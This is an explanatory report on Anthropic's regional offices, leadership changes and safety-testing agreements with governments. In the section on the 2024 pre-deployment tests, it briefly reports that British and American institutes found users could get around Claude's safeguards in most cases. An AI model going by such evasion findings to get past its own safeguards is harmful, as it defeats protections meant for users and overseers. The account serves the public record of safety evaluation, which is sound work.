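# Anthropic's international leadership and regional offices

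## The first European offices and Guillaume Princen's appointment, 2023 to August 2025

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Chris Ciauri has led its business outside the United States since September 2025 as Managing Director of International. Anthropic hired Guillaume Princen in April 2025 to run its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). He now has a narrower role in the region, which Anthropic describes as head of startups, mid-market and digital native businesses.

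An AI company's regional office can employ sales staff to find and support business customers, researchers to build and test models, and policy staff to talk to governments. An office near a strong university lets the company hire people who would rather not move to California. A local subsidiary signs contracts and deals with regulators. Of Anthropic's first three European offices, Dublin became the legal base, Zurich became a research site, and London combined several of these functions.

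Much of the policy work concerns AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain announced the first one in November 2023, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. A year later that institute, now the AI Security Institute, counted ten such bodies in an international network. Companies and governments often put their cooperation into a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what they intend to do together. MOUs usually aren't legally binding.

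### London, Dublin and Zurich

Anthropic opened its first European office in London. Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)* gives 19 January 2023 as the date Anthropic's British subsidiary was incorporated, and Silicon Republic's *Anthropic is the latest AI giant to open an office in Dublin* (2024) dates the office to that May. British headcount rose from six to 43 during 2024, and staff costs rose from £3.6 million to £24 million, according to City AM's *Anthropic*, a report on the subsidiary's filed accounts. The 2024 costs come to almost £560,000 per employee, though about two fifths of that was share-based pay. By 2026, roughly 60 of about 200 British staff were researchers, according to National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*.

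Dublin followed in 2024. Anthropic announced the office in March, when Claude was not yet available in the EU, Silicon Republic noted. It launched there two months later. The first hires were to be in legal work, sales and people operations, and a spokesman told The Irish Times that the company wanted only a small presence by the end of the year (*AI company Anthropic to open office in Dublin*, 2024). *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (March 2026), from IDA Ireland, the state agency responsible for attracting foreign investment, described a six-fold increase in office space to 21,000 square feet, which implies that the earlier premises had about 3,500. Press coverage of the London and Dublin openings does not name a first head of either office.

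Anthropic said it chose Dublin for the city's talent, its startups and the number of big technology firms already there. It also told RTÉ that it was setting up an Irish entity and hoped to have Ireland as its "main establishment" (*AI startup Anthropic to open Dublin office*). Under EU data protection law, the location of a company's main establishment determines which national regulator takes the lead in supervising it.

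Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom contract with Anthropic's Dublin company, Anthropic Ireland, Limited. This includes British businesses even though Anthropic has a subsidiary in London. Businesses elsewhere contract with the American parent, Anthropic, PBC. Irish law governs the European contracts, and if the two sides cannot settle a dispute within 45 days, either may take it to a single arbitrator in Dublin. Consumers in the EEA and Switzerland also contract with Anthropic Ireland, under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for those countries. Anthropic Ireland is also the data controller, the party legally responsible for personal data, according to a copy of Anthropic's privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

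American law can still affect customers with an Irish contract. The commercial terms bar customers from providing access to Claude wherever US law prohibits it, and they allow Anthropic to suspend the service if it reasonably believes that applicable law forbids supplying it. A manufacturer in Munich could therefore lose access because of a US government decision, even if its contract provides for arbitration in Dublin under Irish law.

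The third office, in Zurich, was for research. Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich* dates the company's choice of the city to November 2024, while Anthropic dates the opening to early 2025. On 13 February 2025 the company named Neil Houlsby as the office's head. Houlsby came from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on vision transformers (which apply the neural network design behind language models to images) and on more efficient ways of adapting large models to new tasks. The Zurich team was to work on Claude's handling of images and other material besides text.

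The case for Zurich rested on the people already there. Google DeepMind has researchers in the city, the technical university ETH Zurich trains more, and Houlsby had lived in the region for over ten years. The Greater Zurich Area exists to attract companies, so its praise for the local regulation and quality of life is weak evidence. OpenAI's decision to open its own Zurich office is better evidence. Like Anthropic, it hired from Google DeepMind to work on multimodal models, and it put three of DeepMind's computer vision engineers in charge of the office.

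### Britain's first tests of Claude and the 2025 memorandum

The London office opened in the month that the British government began seeking commitments from the leading AI companies. On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who agreed to work closely with a new taskforce on AI, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Less than three weeks later, Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. That November, governments and companies at the first global AI Safety Summit agreed a plan for testing models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

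The earliest publicly recorded British test of an unreleased Claude model came in June 2024. Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this "a rare move" and reported that the institute was thought to have previously received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

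It is less clear how much access the testers had. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from launch day, inferred that the institute had very shallow access. He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper, and that its documentation described as internal the techniques for getting answers out of a model that would normally refuse. Access matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and testers who cannot get past the refusal learn little about that ability. His argument relies on what Anthropic did not say, so it gives a reason for doubt but is not conclusive.

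There is much more detail on the next test. In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes both examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) identifies the findings as the first that the two had shared on a model, although each ran its own tests. They compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the American standards agency, contains these results among others:

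| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

Claude came out ahead in cybersecurity on the British tasks, some of which the institute had written privately, and slightly behind on the American ones. NIST warned that gaps this small may be noise. Both institutes also found that users could get around the model's safeguards in most cases or routinely, as with other companies' models. The British institute published nothing from its biological tests. Anthropic received the findings before releasing the model, but the public did not see them until 19 November, four weeks after it went on sale. NIST did not report whether Anthropic had changed anything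 in response.

These tests were already under way when Anthropic and the British government signed their memorandum on 13 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed for Britain and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the company. The main project in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is to explore how AI tools could improve how citizens find government information and services online. The two sides also intended to continue research with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI. For future work, the memorandum lists scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for startups and universities, and the use of Anthropic's Economic Index, the company's published data on how people use Claude.

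The memorandum contains no sums of money, deadlines or staff numbers. It is expressly voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves the government's future purchasing decisions open. Anthropic's own announcement omitted those last points. The clearest result so far is a Claude-based assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, that answers questions and guides people through official procedures. The assistant began as a pilot, and Anthropic calls it one of the first major outcomes of the memorandum.

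Critics noticed that the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, the same day it published the memorandum. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, covered the two events together. The deal was also among the first private partnerships of Britain's new Sovereign AI unit, according to UKTN's *UK government strikes deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services* (2025), though an American company was an odd early partner for a unit with that name.

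"Drops" is too strong, because the memorandum provides for continued work on security risks and the institute kept testing models. A better objection is that all of this depends on the companies' goodwill. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) observed that no rulebook obliges developers to submit their models, and reported concern in civil society that OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with the testers. Events in 2026 support the first point. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported that in April the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. By September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit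 its latest model.

Sunak, who had obtained the original promise of access, later became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. The *Business Appointment Application* from ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, dates from September 2025.

### Guillaume Princen as head of EMEA

By spring 2025 Anthropic had three European offices and a growing list of customers, including BMW, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the French railway SNCF. On 7 April it named Princen as Head of EMEA. He had joined the payments company Stripe in 2014 as its first employee outside the United States and spent seven years there, building its European business and opening 12 offices, by Anthropic's count. He then became chief executive of Mooncard, a European expense management software company. Earlier in his career he was a consultant at McKinsey.

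Princen said in French Tech Journal's *Anthropic's Guillaume Princen* that he knew Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and a former Stripe executive, and that they spoke before he took the job. He also compared the two industries, saying that payments, like AI, were something that societies "collectively want to see go well".

When it announced the appointment, Anthropic promised more than 100 new jobs, mainly in Dublin and London, across sales, engineering, research and business operations. The announcement gave the deadline as "this year" in one place and "over the next year" in another. In July Tech.eu's *"Large companies need safety", says Anthropic's European boss* described the hiring as a doubling of EMEA staff to around 200. Later figures suggest that the company went well past that total. In March 2026 RTÉ reported that 200 further jobs would bring the Irish headcount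 close to 300, which implies that nearly 100 people already worked there. In May Reuters's *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026) put the London headcount at about 200. Both figures are from 2026, so they cannot show whether Anthropic met the earlier deadline of the end of 2025.

In interviews during the summer of 2025, Princen mainly argued that safety attracts customers. He told Tech.eu that large European companies need to trust that a model will not "start hallucinating", and said he heard this from customers every day. He told French Tech Journal that trust matters more in EMEA than elsewhere in the world. ITPro's *Anthropic ramps up European expansion with fresh hiring spree* had already described the wording of the April announcement as an attempt to set the company apart from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

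This is a salesman's report of what customers want, and the safety it describes is mostly reliability rather than protection against the cyber and biological risks that the institutes test for. Anthropic's commercial contract also fits poorly with the pitch. Customers accept that they should not rely on Claude's factual statements without checking them. The company gives no warranty of accuracy and limits most liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months, so the customer bears most of the loss from a hallucination. Such clauses are common in software contracts and are not evidence that Claude is better or worse than its rivals.

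Princen was wary of the EU AI Act, the Union's law on artificial intelligence. He accepted that AI models carry risks, but he stressed the danger that regulation would hamper innovation and keep European companies from getting the most out of the technology. A year later, in 2026, Anthropic's own adviser, Sunak, told The Star that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." He was defending the British institute, not answering Princen, and an institute that relies on voluntary access is a much lighter instrument than the AI Act. Still, his point applies to Princen's argument, which lacks an account of who would check the models if the rules were weaker.

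French Tech Journal asked Princen how an American company deals with European fears of losing digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country depends on. He answered that Anthropic does not train its models on customer data by default, and that customers value its attention to safety. Anthropic's commercial terms do prohibit such training on business customers' data. But his answer addresses privacy and quality, while Europeans also worry about dependence, including who can switch the service off and under whose law. The export and suspension clauses in the same terms do not resolve that concern. British officials have accepted some dependence because they lack an alternative. According to National Technology News, they acknowledge that Britain has no domestic rival to the leading American companies, even as governments try to rely less on foreign providers.

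While Meta was luring researchers from OpenAI and Apple, Princen told Tech.eu that Anthropic was "not looking specifically to poach" from other laboratories, though he said some recruits did come from them. Five months earlier, *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office* (Davies, 2025) had described Houlsby's move to Zurich as poaching. One senior hire does not disprove Princen's qualified statement, and most of the jobs he was filling were in Dublin and London. But Anthropic chose Zurich for its research office in large part because people from a rival laboratory were there.

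## Chris Ciauri's appointment and the reorganisation of Europe, September 2025 to 2026

On 26 September 2025, less than six months after hiring Princen, Anthropic named Chris Ciauri its Managing Director of International. Ciauri had run the EMEA operations of Salesforce and Google Cloud, and in 2023 he became chief executive of Unily, a software company, according to CRN's *Anthropic Hires Google Cloud, Unily Vet In Global Push With ‘Extraordinary’ Demand*. Anthropic says he "helped scale" Salesforce's EMEA revenue from under $200 million to over $3 billion in a decade, or about 31% a year. Salesforce was also growing quickly elsewhere, so the figure is better evidence that Ciauri can manage a fast-growing sales organisation than that he caused the growth.

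When Ciauri joined Anthropic, he called it "the No. 1 enterprise AI platform". The company based its claim to the largest market share on a report by Menlo Ventures, one of Anthropic's investors.

### Reporting lines

Paul Smith had recently become Anthropic's first chief commercial officer. When it announced Ciauri's appointment, Anthropic wrote that he was joining Smith's "international leadership group", "working alongside" Princen, Hidetoshi Tojo (head of Japan) and Kate Jensen (head of the Americas). This probably means that Ciauri reported to Smith. His position relative to Princen and Tojo was less clear. "Alongside" implies that they were equals, but both men ran territories that Ciauri's title also covered. Anthropic did not state who reported to whom, either then or when it divided up EMEA in November.

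Since then Ciauri has acted like the regional heads' superior. He presented the November reorganisation on the company's behalf and opened the Milan office in May 2026. Anthropic quoted him when it appointed new heads in South Korea and in Australia and New Zealand. The heads outside the Americas therefore probably report to Ciauri, and he probably reports to Smith. This inference rests on who speaks in press releases, which is weaker evidence than a published reporting line.

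Ciauri's job is commercial, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic later named chief global affairs officer, handles diplomacy with governments. Ciauri's statements in company announcements mostly concern demand and trust, much like Princen's earlier pitch. In November 2025 he described European business leaders as "clear-eyed" about AI's opportunities and the need for safety and reliability. In Milan he promised Italy "a safe AI transition". He has been more specific about hiring, usually when talking to reporters.

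### Usage and revenue outside the United States

Anthropic justified the expansion partly with its usage data. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, and use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in America. The company said it had over 300,000 business customers, up from under 1,000 two years before. Among other gains by customers abroad, it reported that NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, had become about 20% more productive and that Novo Nordisk had cut the time it spent on clinical documentation from over ten weeks to ten minutes. Anthropic did not explain how the customers had measured these gains.

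Its revenue was much more concentrated in the United States. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reported, from a draft of the filing, that revenue rose from $400 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. According to press reports on the draft, about a third of the 2025 total, or roughly $1.5 billion, came from outside the United States.

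Both shares can be right because they measure different things. The 80% measures consumer use of Claude, including use by people who pay nothing, and leaves out businesses that build Claude into their own products. The one-third share measures revenue, and one large company can pay more than thousands of individual subscribers combined. Customers and users can also be in different countries. If an American software company builds a product on Claude and sells it to Germans, Anthropic's customer is American even though the users are in Germany.

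A made-up example shows how the two figures can both be true. Suppose that consumers supplied a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and that their payments were split among countries in the same proportions as their use. Foreign consumers would then account for 16% of all revenue, and foreign businesses would need to add only another 17% to bring the foreign share to a third.

Whether the gap supports opening sales offices depends on its cause. Foreign users may be willing to pay once someone local can negotiate a contract and answer a legal department's questions. Or they may have less money, or be happy with the free version. Consumer usage data doesn't show which explanation is right, and the new offices mostly sell to businesses anyway.

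In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) described EMEA as its fastest-growing region, with run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) more than nine times as high as a year earlier. The number of EMEA customers worth over $100,000 a year had grown more than tenfold. The company gave no amounts, and growth on this scale was normal for Anthropic at the time, since its worldwide revenue rose more than elevenfold between 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because run-rate and annual revenue can differ widely. For example, Anthropic's worldwide run-rate had already passed $5 billion in August 2025, more than it earned in the whole of that year.

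### The plan to triple international staff

Anthropic promised to triple its international workforce when it appointed Ciauri. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Names Chris Ciauri Managing Director of International as It Triples Global* (2025) relayed the promise from the company's post on X, which named Dublin, Tokyo, London and Zurich. Anthropic employed around 1,000 people worldwide at the time, according to UNLEASH (2025), but the announcement gave no starting number for staff outside the United States, so outsiders cannot say exactly how many employees would meet the target.

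Sifted put Anthropic's European headcount at 100 in April 2025, and Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) put it at nearly 200 that November. By spring 2026 London had about 200 staff and Dublin nearly 100, so Anthropic employed about 50% more people in those two cities than it had in all of Europe in November. Their combined total was about half of the almost 600 needed to triple the November figure, but it excludes staff in Zurich, Paris, Munich and Milan.

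Anthropic also said in November that it had tripled its EMEA staff over the past year. Most of that growth came before Ciauri arrived, so it does not fulfil the September promise. In May 2026 Reuters still described the promised tripling as a plan. A month later FW.MEDIA's *ANTHROPIC recrute le patron IA d'ORANGE pour accélérer son développement en Europe* (2026) reported that the company intended to reach the target before its shares went on sale. Anthropic filed publicly for the sale on 26 October and began its roadshow of investor presentations on 10 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

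Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, reported from the public filing that revenue per employee rose about 371% in one year, to 4.7 times its previous level. If that year was 2025, when revenue grew about 11.5-fold, the company's total workforce grew roughly 2.4-fold. Tripling the international staff would then mean hiring abroad only somewhat faster than Anthropic was already hiring overall.

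Foreign offices may also help Anthropic recruit, since an engineer who cannot get an American visa can still work for it in London or Zurich. The company warned investors that changes to immigration policy, in the United States and elsewhere, "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees", but it did not present its European offices as a remedy.

### Paris, Munich and the division of EMEA

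Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich on 7 November 2025 and opened both before the end of the year, according to Reuters. The company called them regional hubs for sales, partnerships and policy work. L'Oréal and Sanofi in France and BMW and SAP in Germany already used Claude. That is a better reason for choosing these two countries than their place among the top 20 for Claude use per person, which Anthropic also mentioned, since 18 other countries ranked there too.

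Anthropic also backed two student hackathons at the Technical University of Munich, two more with the French group Unaite, and an exhibition by the LAS Art Foundation in Berlin.

In the same announcement Anthropic split up the region that Princen had run since April:

| Part of the business | Head | Remit |
|---|---|---|
| EMEA North | Pip White | UK and Ireland, Benelux, the Nordic countries, Israel |
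| EMEA South | Thomas Remy | France, Italy, Spain and Portugal, the Middle East, Africa |
| DACH and CEE | Vacant in November 2025 | Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Central and Eastern Europe |
| Startups, mid-market and digital native businesses | Guillaume Princen | These types of customer throughout EMEA |

White works from London and previously worked at Salesforce, Google and Slack. Remy, based in Paris, spent 11 years at Google Cloud. Anthropic promised to name the head for the German-speaking countries and Central and Eastern Europe later. It has since posted a job listing, *Manager, Enterprise Sales*, for a sales manager in Munich to pursue large financial institutions in that territory.

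Three of the posts are defined by geography, and Princen's is defined by type of customer. "Digital native" companies built their business on software from the start, such as the German online bank N26 or the French medical booking service Doctolib. Princen would therefore handle N26, while the head of the German-speaking region would handle BMW. The arrangement lets sales staff specialise, which helps because a startup can often adopt a new tool in days, while a carmaker may need months of legal and security checks. It also leaves room for disputes over who handles a startup once it becomes a large company.

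Ciauri called the result a "bigger, broader, and highly specialized leadership team". He, White and Remy had all worked at Google, and he and White had also worked at Salesforce, so people who had sold software to large companies now held the most senior known posts in the region. Remy was responsible for Africa and the Middle East, but none of the 12 cities where Anthropic had offices that November was in either region.

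### Princen's later post

Princen lost most of EMEA's large companies seven months after he took charge of them. Anthropic presented the change as part of building a larger team and gave no other reason. Event pages have since given his title inconsistently. Slush's *Guillaume Princen* (2025), a speaker page for a Helsinki startup event held later that month, still listed him as Head of EMEA. IPEM's *Guillaume PRINCEN*, for a September 2026 conference, used the same old title in its heading, but its biography called him "Head of International - Startups & Digital Native", based in Paris.

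The title in the biography is very probably the current one. Anthropic had replaced the Head of EMEA post almost a year earlier, and event organisers can keep using an old title for a long time, as the Slush page shows. Under the newer title, Princen would also handle startups and digital native companies outside EMEA, while medium-sized businesses are no longer mentioned. Aiden Blake is head of startup sales for EMEA, according to Dina (2026) in *‘The real trust, I think, happens in person,’ says Anthropic’s Blake*. This fits with the change, since someone else would need to run startup sales in EMEA if Princen's work has spread to other regions.

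In October 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition* (Constantin, 2026) went further and called Princen "head of international" and Anthropic's top sales executive outside the United States. That would put him in Ciauri's job. Most likely, someone shortened Princen's longer title and dropped the part about startups. Anthropic still called Ciauri its Managing Director of International in 2026 and is not known to have announced a successor.

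Constantin covered a summit in Dublin where Princen talked about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. "By definition, there's more risk with them," he told Bloomberg TV. Dario Amodei had taken a narrower position in July, writing that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Princen has a point about control, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or stop them from removing its safeguards. Constantin also cited tests in which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests for help with cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology, while Claude consistently refused.

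But how much harm a model can do depends on its abilities, so a weak model is not dangerous just because it is open. Closed models fail too, as the 2024 tests of Claude's safeguards showed. Princen also had a commercial interest in the argument. The French company Mistral had launched a large open-weight competitor eight days earlier and was promoting it to Europeans who wanted to depend less on American suppliers.

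### European growth in 2026

Anthropic opened its sixth European office, in Milan, on 28 May 2026. Ciauri had told Corriere della Sera that Italy was "a natural next step" after France and Germany. Shortly before the opening, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, and the Vatican invited Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah to speak at the encyclical's presentation. The commercial reasons for the office included existing Italian customers. According to Anthropic, the payments company Satispay had used Claude to fit 18 months of planned software work into seven months, and Claude co-authored most code changes at the app company Bending Spoons.

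The Next Web's *Anthropic to open a Milan office, lining the Italy push up behind* reported that, before the office opened, Remy's team in Paris looked after Italian customers and the company had not named a country manager. By September, Forbes Italia was calling Mattia Gamberoni the country manager. The Next Web also reported the sales pitch that Italian companies could use an American model under compliance arrangements they manage locally. This answers some worries about oversight, but not the worry about suspension under American law.

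London is due to grow the most. Ciauri told Reuters that its new office would have 800 employees, four times the number there at the time. He also said that Milan, Paris and Munich would each get "a lot bigger", but gave no hiring figure for Milan. Anthropic's EMEA headquarters is in Dublin, but its planned growth there is much smaller, to nearly 300 people.

Some of the hiring is for product work as well as sales. Steve Jarrett, who had led AI at the French telecoms company Orange since 2019, was due to join Anthropic in Paris on 25 August to adapt its products for European and African markets. At Orange, which has 130,000 employees, he had worked on speech models for African languages such as Wolof and Swahili, FW.MEDIA reported. That experience is useful because Anthropic covers Africa from Paris.

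Anthropic may also expand through a company that it only partly owns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was setting up a consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm. The consultancy would place engineers inside businesses to help them build and use AI tools. The two firms reportedly expected to launch it by the end of 2026, with offices in London and Berlin. The Financial Times cited people familiar with the plan, and both firms declined to comment. Anthropic already backs a similar venture in the United States, and OpenAI has one too.

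The consultancy would help the many companies that buy access to a model but lack the staff to use it, which sales offices cannot do alone. It would also put Anthropic in competition with Accenture and the large accounting firms. Part of its early business is likely to come from companies that Hg owns, so its first contracts would be weak evidence of demand from other companies. The plan emerged a week after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter.

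## Offices and government agreements in Asia-Pacific, October 2025 to October 2026

Anthropic opened its first Asia-Pacific office in Tokyo in October 2025, followed by offices in Bengaluru, Sydney, Seoul and Singapore in 2026. In Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, it signed a cooperation agreement with the government or its AI safety institute within a month of opening the office. It announced no similar agreement when it opened its office in India.

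### Tokyo and Bengaluru

The Tokyo office opened in the last week of October 2025 under Hidetoshi Tojo, Representative Director and President of Anthropic in Japan. Amodei travelled to Tokyo, met Prime Minister Takaichi and called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business".

Japan's large companies were a better reason for choosing it than its usage data, which placed it only in the top quarter of countries for AI adoption in Anthropic's Economic Index. Rakuten, an online retail group, was using Claude for autonomous coding, and Nomura Research Institute had cut some document analysis from hours to minutes. Classmethod, which sets up cloud systems for other businesses, reported a tenfold gain in productivity and a project in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote 99% of the code. The 99% figure is poor support for the tenfold gain, because programmers also spend time working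 out what to build and checking that it works.

Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office on 16 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Irina Ghose, Managing Director of India, previously held the same title at Microsoft India, where, according to Anthropic, she led the adoption of AI by banks, hospitals, manufacturers and government. The company chose India because it is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, the version of Claude that people use directly, and because nearly half of that use is for computing and mathematics. India's population is large enough that the country could rank second in total use even if use per person were low.

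Anthropic said its run-rate revenue in India had doubled in the four months since it announced the expansion, but gave no amount. Air India was using Claude Code to write its own software more cheaply. Cognizant, an IT services company, was giving Claude to 350,000 employees worldwide, so a deal like that can also bring in many users outside India.

The Bengaluru announcement mentions no agreement with India's government. The nearest equivalent is a project with two organisations, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, to test AI models on Indian tasks in fields such as farming and law. Experts from Indian nonprofits are helping, and Anthropic intends to publish the tests. The tests should show whether Claude gives useful advice to, for example, a Tamil-speaking farmer. A safety institute would also want to test whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, but the announcement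 describes no tests of that kind.

India's statistics ministry has also launched a server that lets AI systems look up official figures. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and donated to the Linux Foundation. Any developer can use the standard, so the server is not evidence of a partnership with Anthropic.

### Sydney, Seoul and Singapore

In October 2025, Anthropic planned to open its third office in the region in Seoul in early 2026 (Anthropic, 2025), but Sydney opened first, in the week of 27 April 2026. Theo Hourmouzis, General Manager of Australia and New Zealand, heads the Sydney office. He previously ran the Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asia business of the American data company Snowflake (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's customers include Commonwealth Bank and the data analytics company Quantium.

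According to W.Media's *Anthropic opens Sydney office as it explores AI infrastructure expansion* (2026), Anthropic chose Sydney because Australians and New Zealanders used Claude heavily for the size of their populations, and because the company was considering computing capacity in the region. A company can rent servers without a sales office, but it needs people to negotiate over land, electricity and planning.

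Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). KiYoung Choi, Representative Director of Korea, also came from Snowflake, where he was general manager for Korea. He had earlier held country leadership posts at Google Cloud, Adobe, Autodesk and Microsoft. When Anthropic appointed him, it said Koreans used Claude at more than 3.5 times the rate expected from the country's population.

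The Korean internet company NAVER had given Claude Code to its entire engineering organisation, and Anthropic said the engineers were using it to "diversify their coding tools". Samsung SDS was introducing Claude across Samsung Electronics. Hanwha Solutions, an energy and chemicals company, used Claude through Amazon's cloud service to meet requirements that data stay in the region.

The Singapore office opened on 14 October 2026. Dale Finlay runs it as general manager for ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Finlay joined after six months as OpenAI's regional go-to-market head, a sales and marketing post (Ang, 2026, *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*). Finlay earlier led Google Cloud's AI sales specialists in Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, and its financial services business in Australia and New Zealand, according to Big Data World Asia's event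 biography, *Dale Finlay*. Anthropic has therefore staffed the region much as it staffed Europe, with people who have sold cloud software to large organisations.

Among the countries where Anthropic opened offices after Sydney, Singapore had the strongest usage figures. Its people used Claude 5.81 times as much as expected for its population, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026). That put it second among 121 countries, behind Australia. Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026) reported that more than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the government's technology agency, used Claude Code. The delivery and ride-hailing company Grab said a Claude sales assistant saved it about 40,000 hours a quarter, roughly the working time of 80 full-time employees.

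Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, was also introducing Claude. GIC led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026, so its decision to use Claude is weaker evidence of demand than the same decision by a customer with no stake in the company. Anthropic had 12 vacancies in Singapore on opening day and declined to say how many people it planned to employ there.

### Japan's agreement on evaluation methods

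Anthropic and Japan's AI Safety Institute, whose director is Akiko Murakami, signed a memorandum of cooperation on 29 October 2025, during Amodei's visit. The institute's official summary is *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* ("We have signed a memorandum with Anthropic", 2025). The two sides agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the abilities, limitations and risks of AI models. They also agreed to keep discussing new developments and to look into tests and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) that could work internationally.

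Claude ranked differently against its rivals in the British and American cyber tests of 2024. Better shared benchmarks could make it easier to tell whether such a difference comes from the model or from the choice of tasks.

But the two sides can exchange methods without the institute receiving a model to test. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed Japan with the United States and Britain as places where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments understand advanced AI. The Japanese summary mentions information sharing but not early access. Anthropic may have given the institute access anyway, or it may have described three different arrangements as if they were the same.

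The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI seven months after the one with Anthropic. According to the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), the OpenAI agreement also covers cyber security, which the summary of Anthropic's does not mention.

### Australia's memorandum and the documents behind it

Amodei and Tim Ayres, Australia's minister for industry and for science, signed an MOU on 1 April 2026. *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026) describes it as the first arrangement under the country's National AI Plan. The Australian Government (2026) has published the full text, so readers can compare it with Anthropic's statements about the agreement.

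On safety, the MOU provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with institutions including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of what new models can do and what risks they pose, including to national security. Anthropic announced that it would also "participate in joint safety and security evaluations", a phrase that does not appear in the MOU. Joint evaluations could count as technical collaborations, but the MOU does not require them.

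The two sides also plan to use the Economic Index to study AI's effects on natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. Most of the other clauses are about exploring or supporting something, but in one of the firmer ones Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for companies that build data centres. The MOU is a statement of intent without legal effect and gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing, grants or regulation.

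The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released a ministerial brief for the signing under freedom of information law. In it, officials wrote that the MOU would operate like a "head agreement", a general document under which the parties may later negotiate detailed ones, for instance on AI safety. Any specific terms for testing would therefore be in a later document.

The brief also lists the government's aims for the meeting with Amodei. The first was to encourage Anthropic to invest and operate in Australia. The others were to recognise the signing and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. The aims did not include access to models for testing, although the suggested talking points mentioned safety alongside investment and research. An email in the same papers shows that the department had consulted Anthropic while drafting the data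 centre expectations. Governments often consult companies on such rules, but the consultation gave Anthropic a chance to comment on the standard before promising to meet it.

Emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released separately cover part of the negotiation. On 6 February a government adviser told Anthropic that officials had accepted its changes to the draft "with only two minor exceptions". The adviser also proposed an extra clause on using AI in the public service, which stayed in the final text. Five days later the draft had support in principle across the government, but the adviser was only then planning meetings about the part that mattered most for safety, which was the Safety Institute's role and how it would work with companies.

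In March, the day after a meeting with Anthropic, the department's acting deputy secretary circulated an updated MOU and a confidentiality deed. A company has good reasons to want a confidentiality deed before it discusses unreleased models or security flaws. Depending on its terms, such a deed could also limit what the institute can later tell the public.

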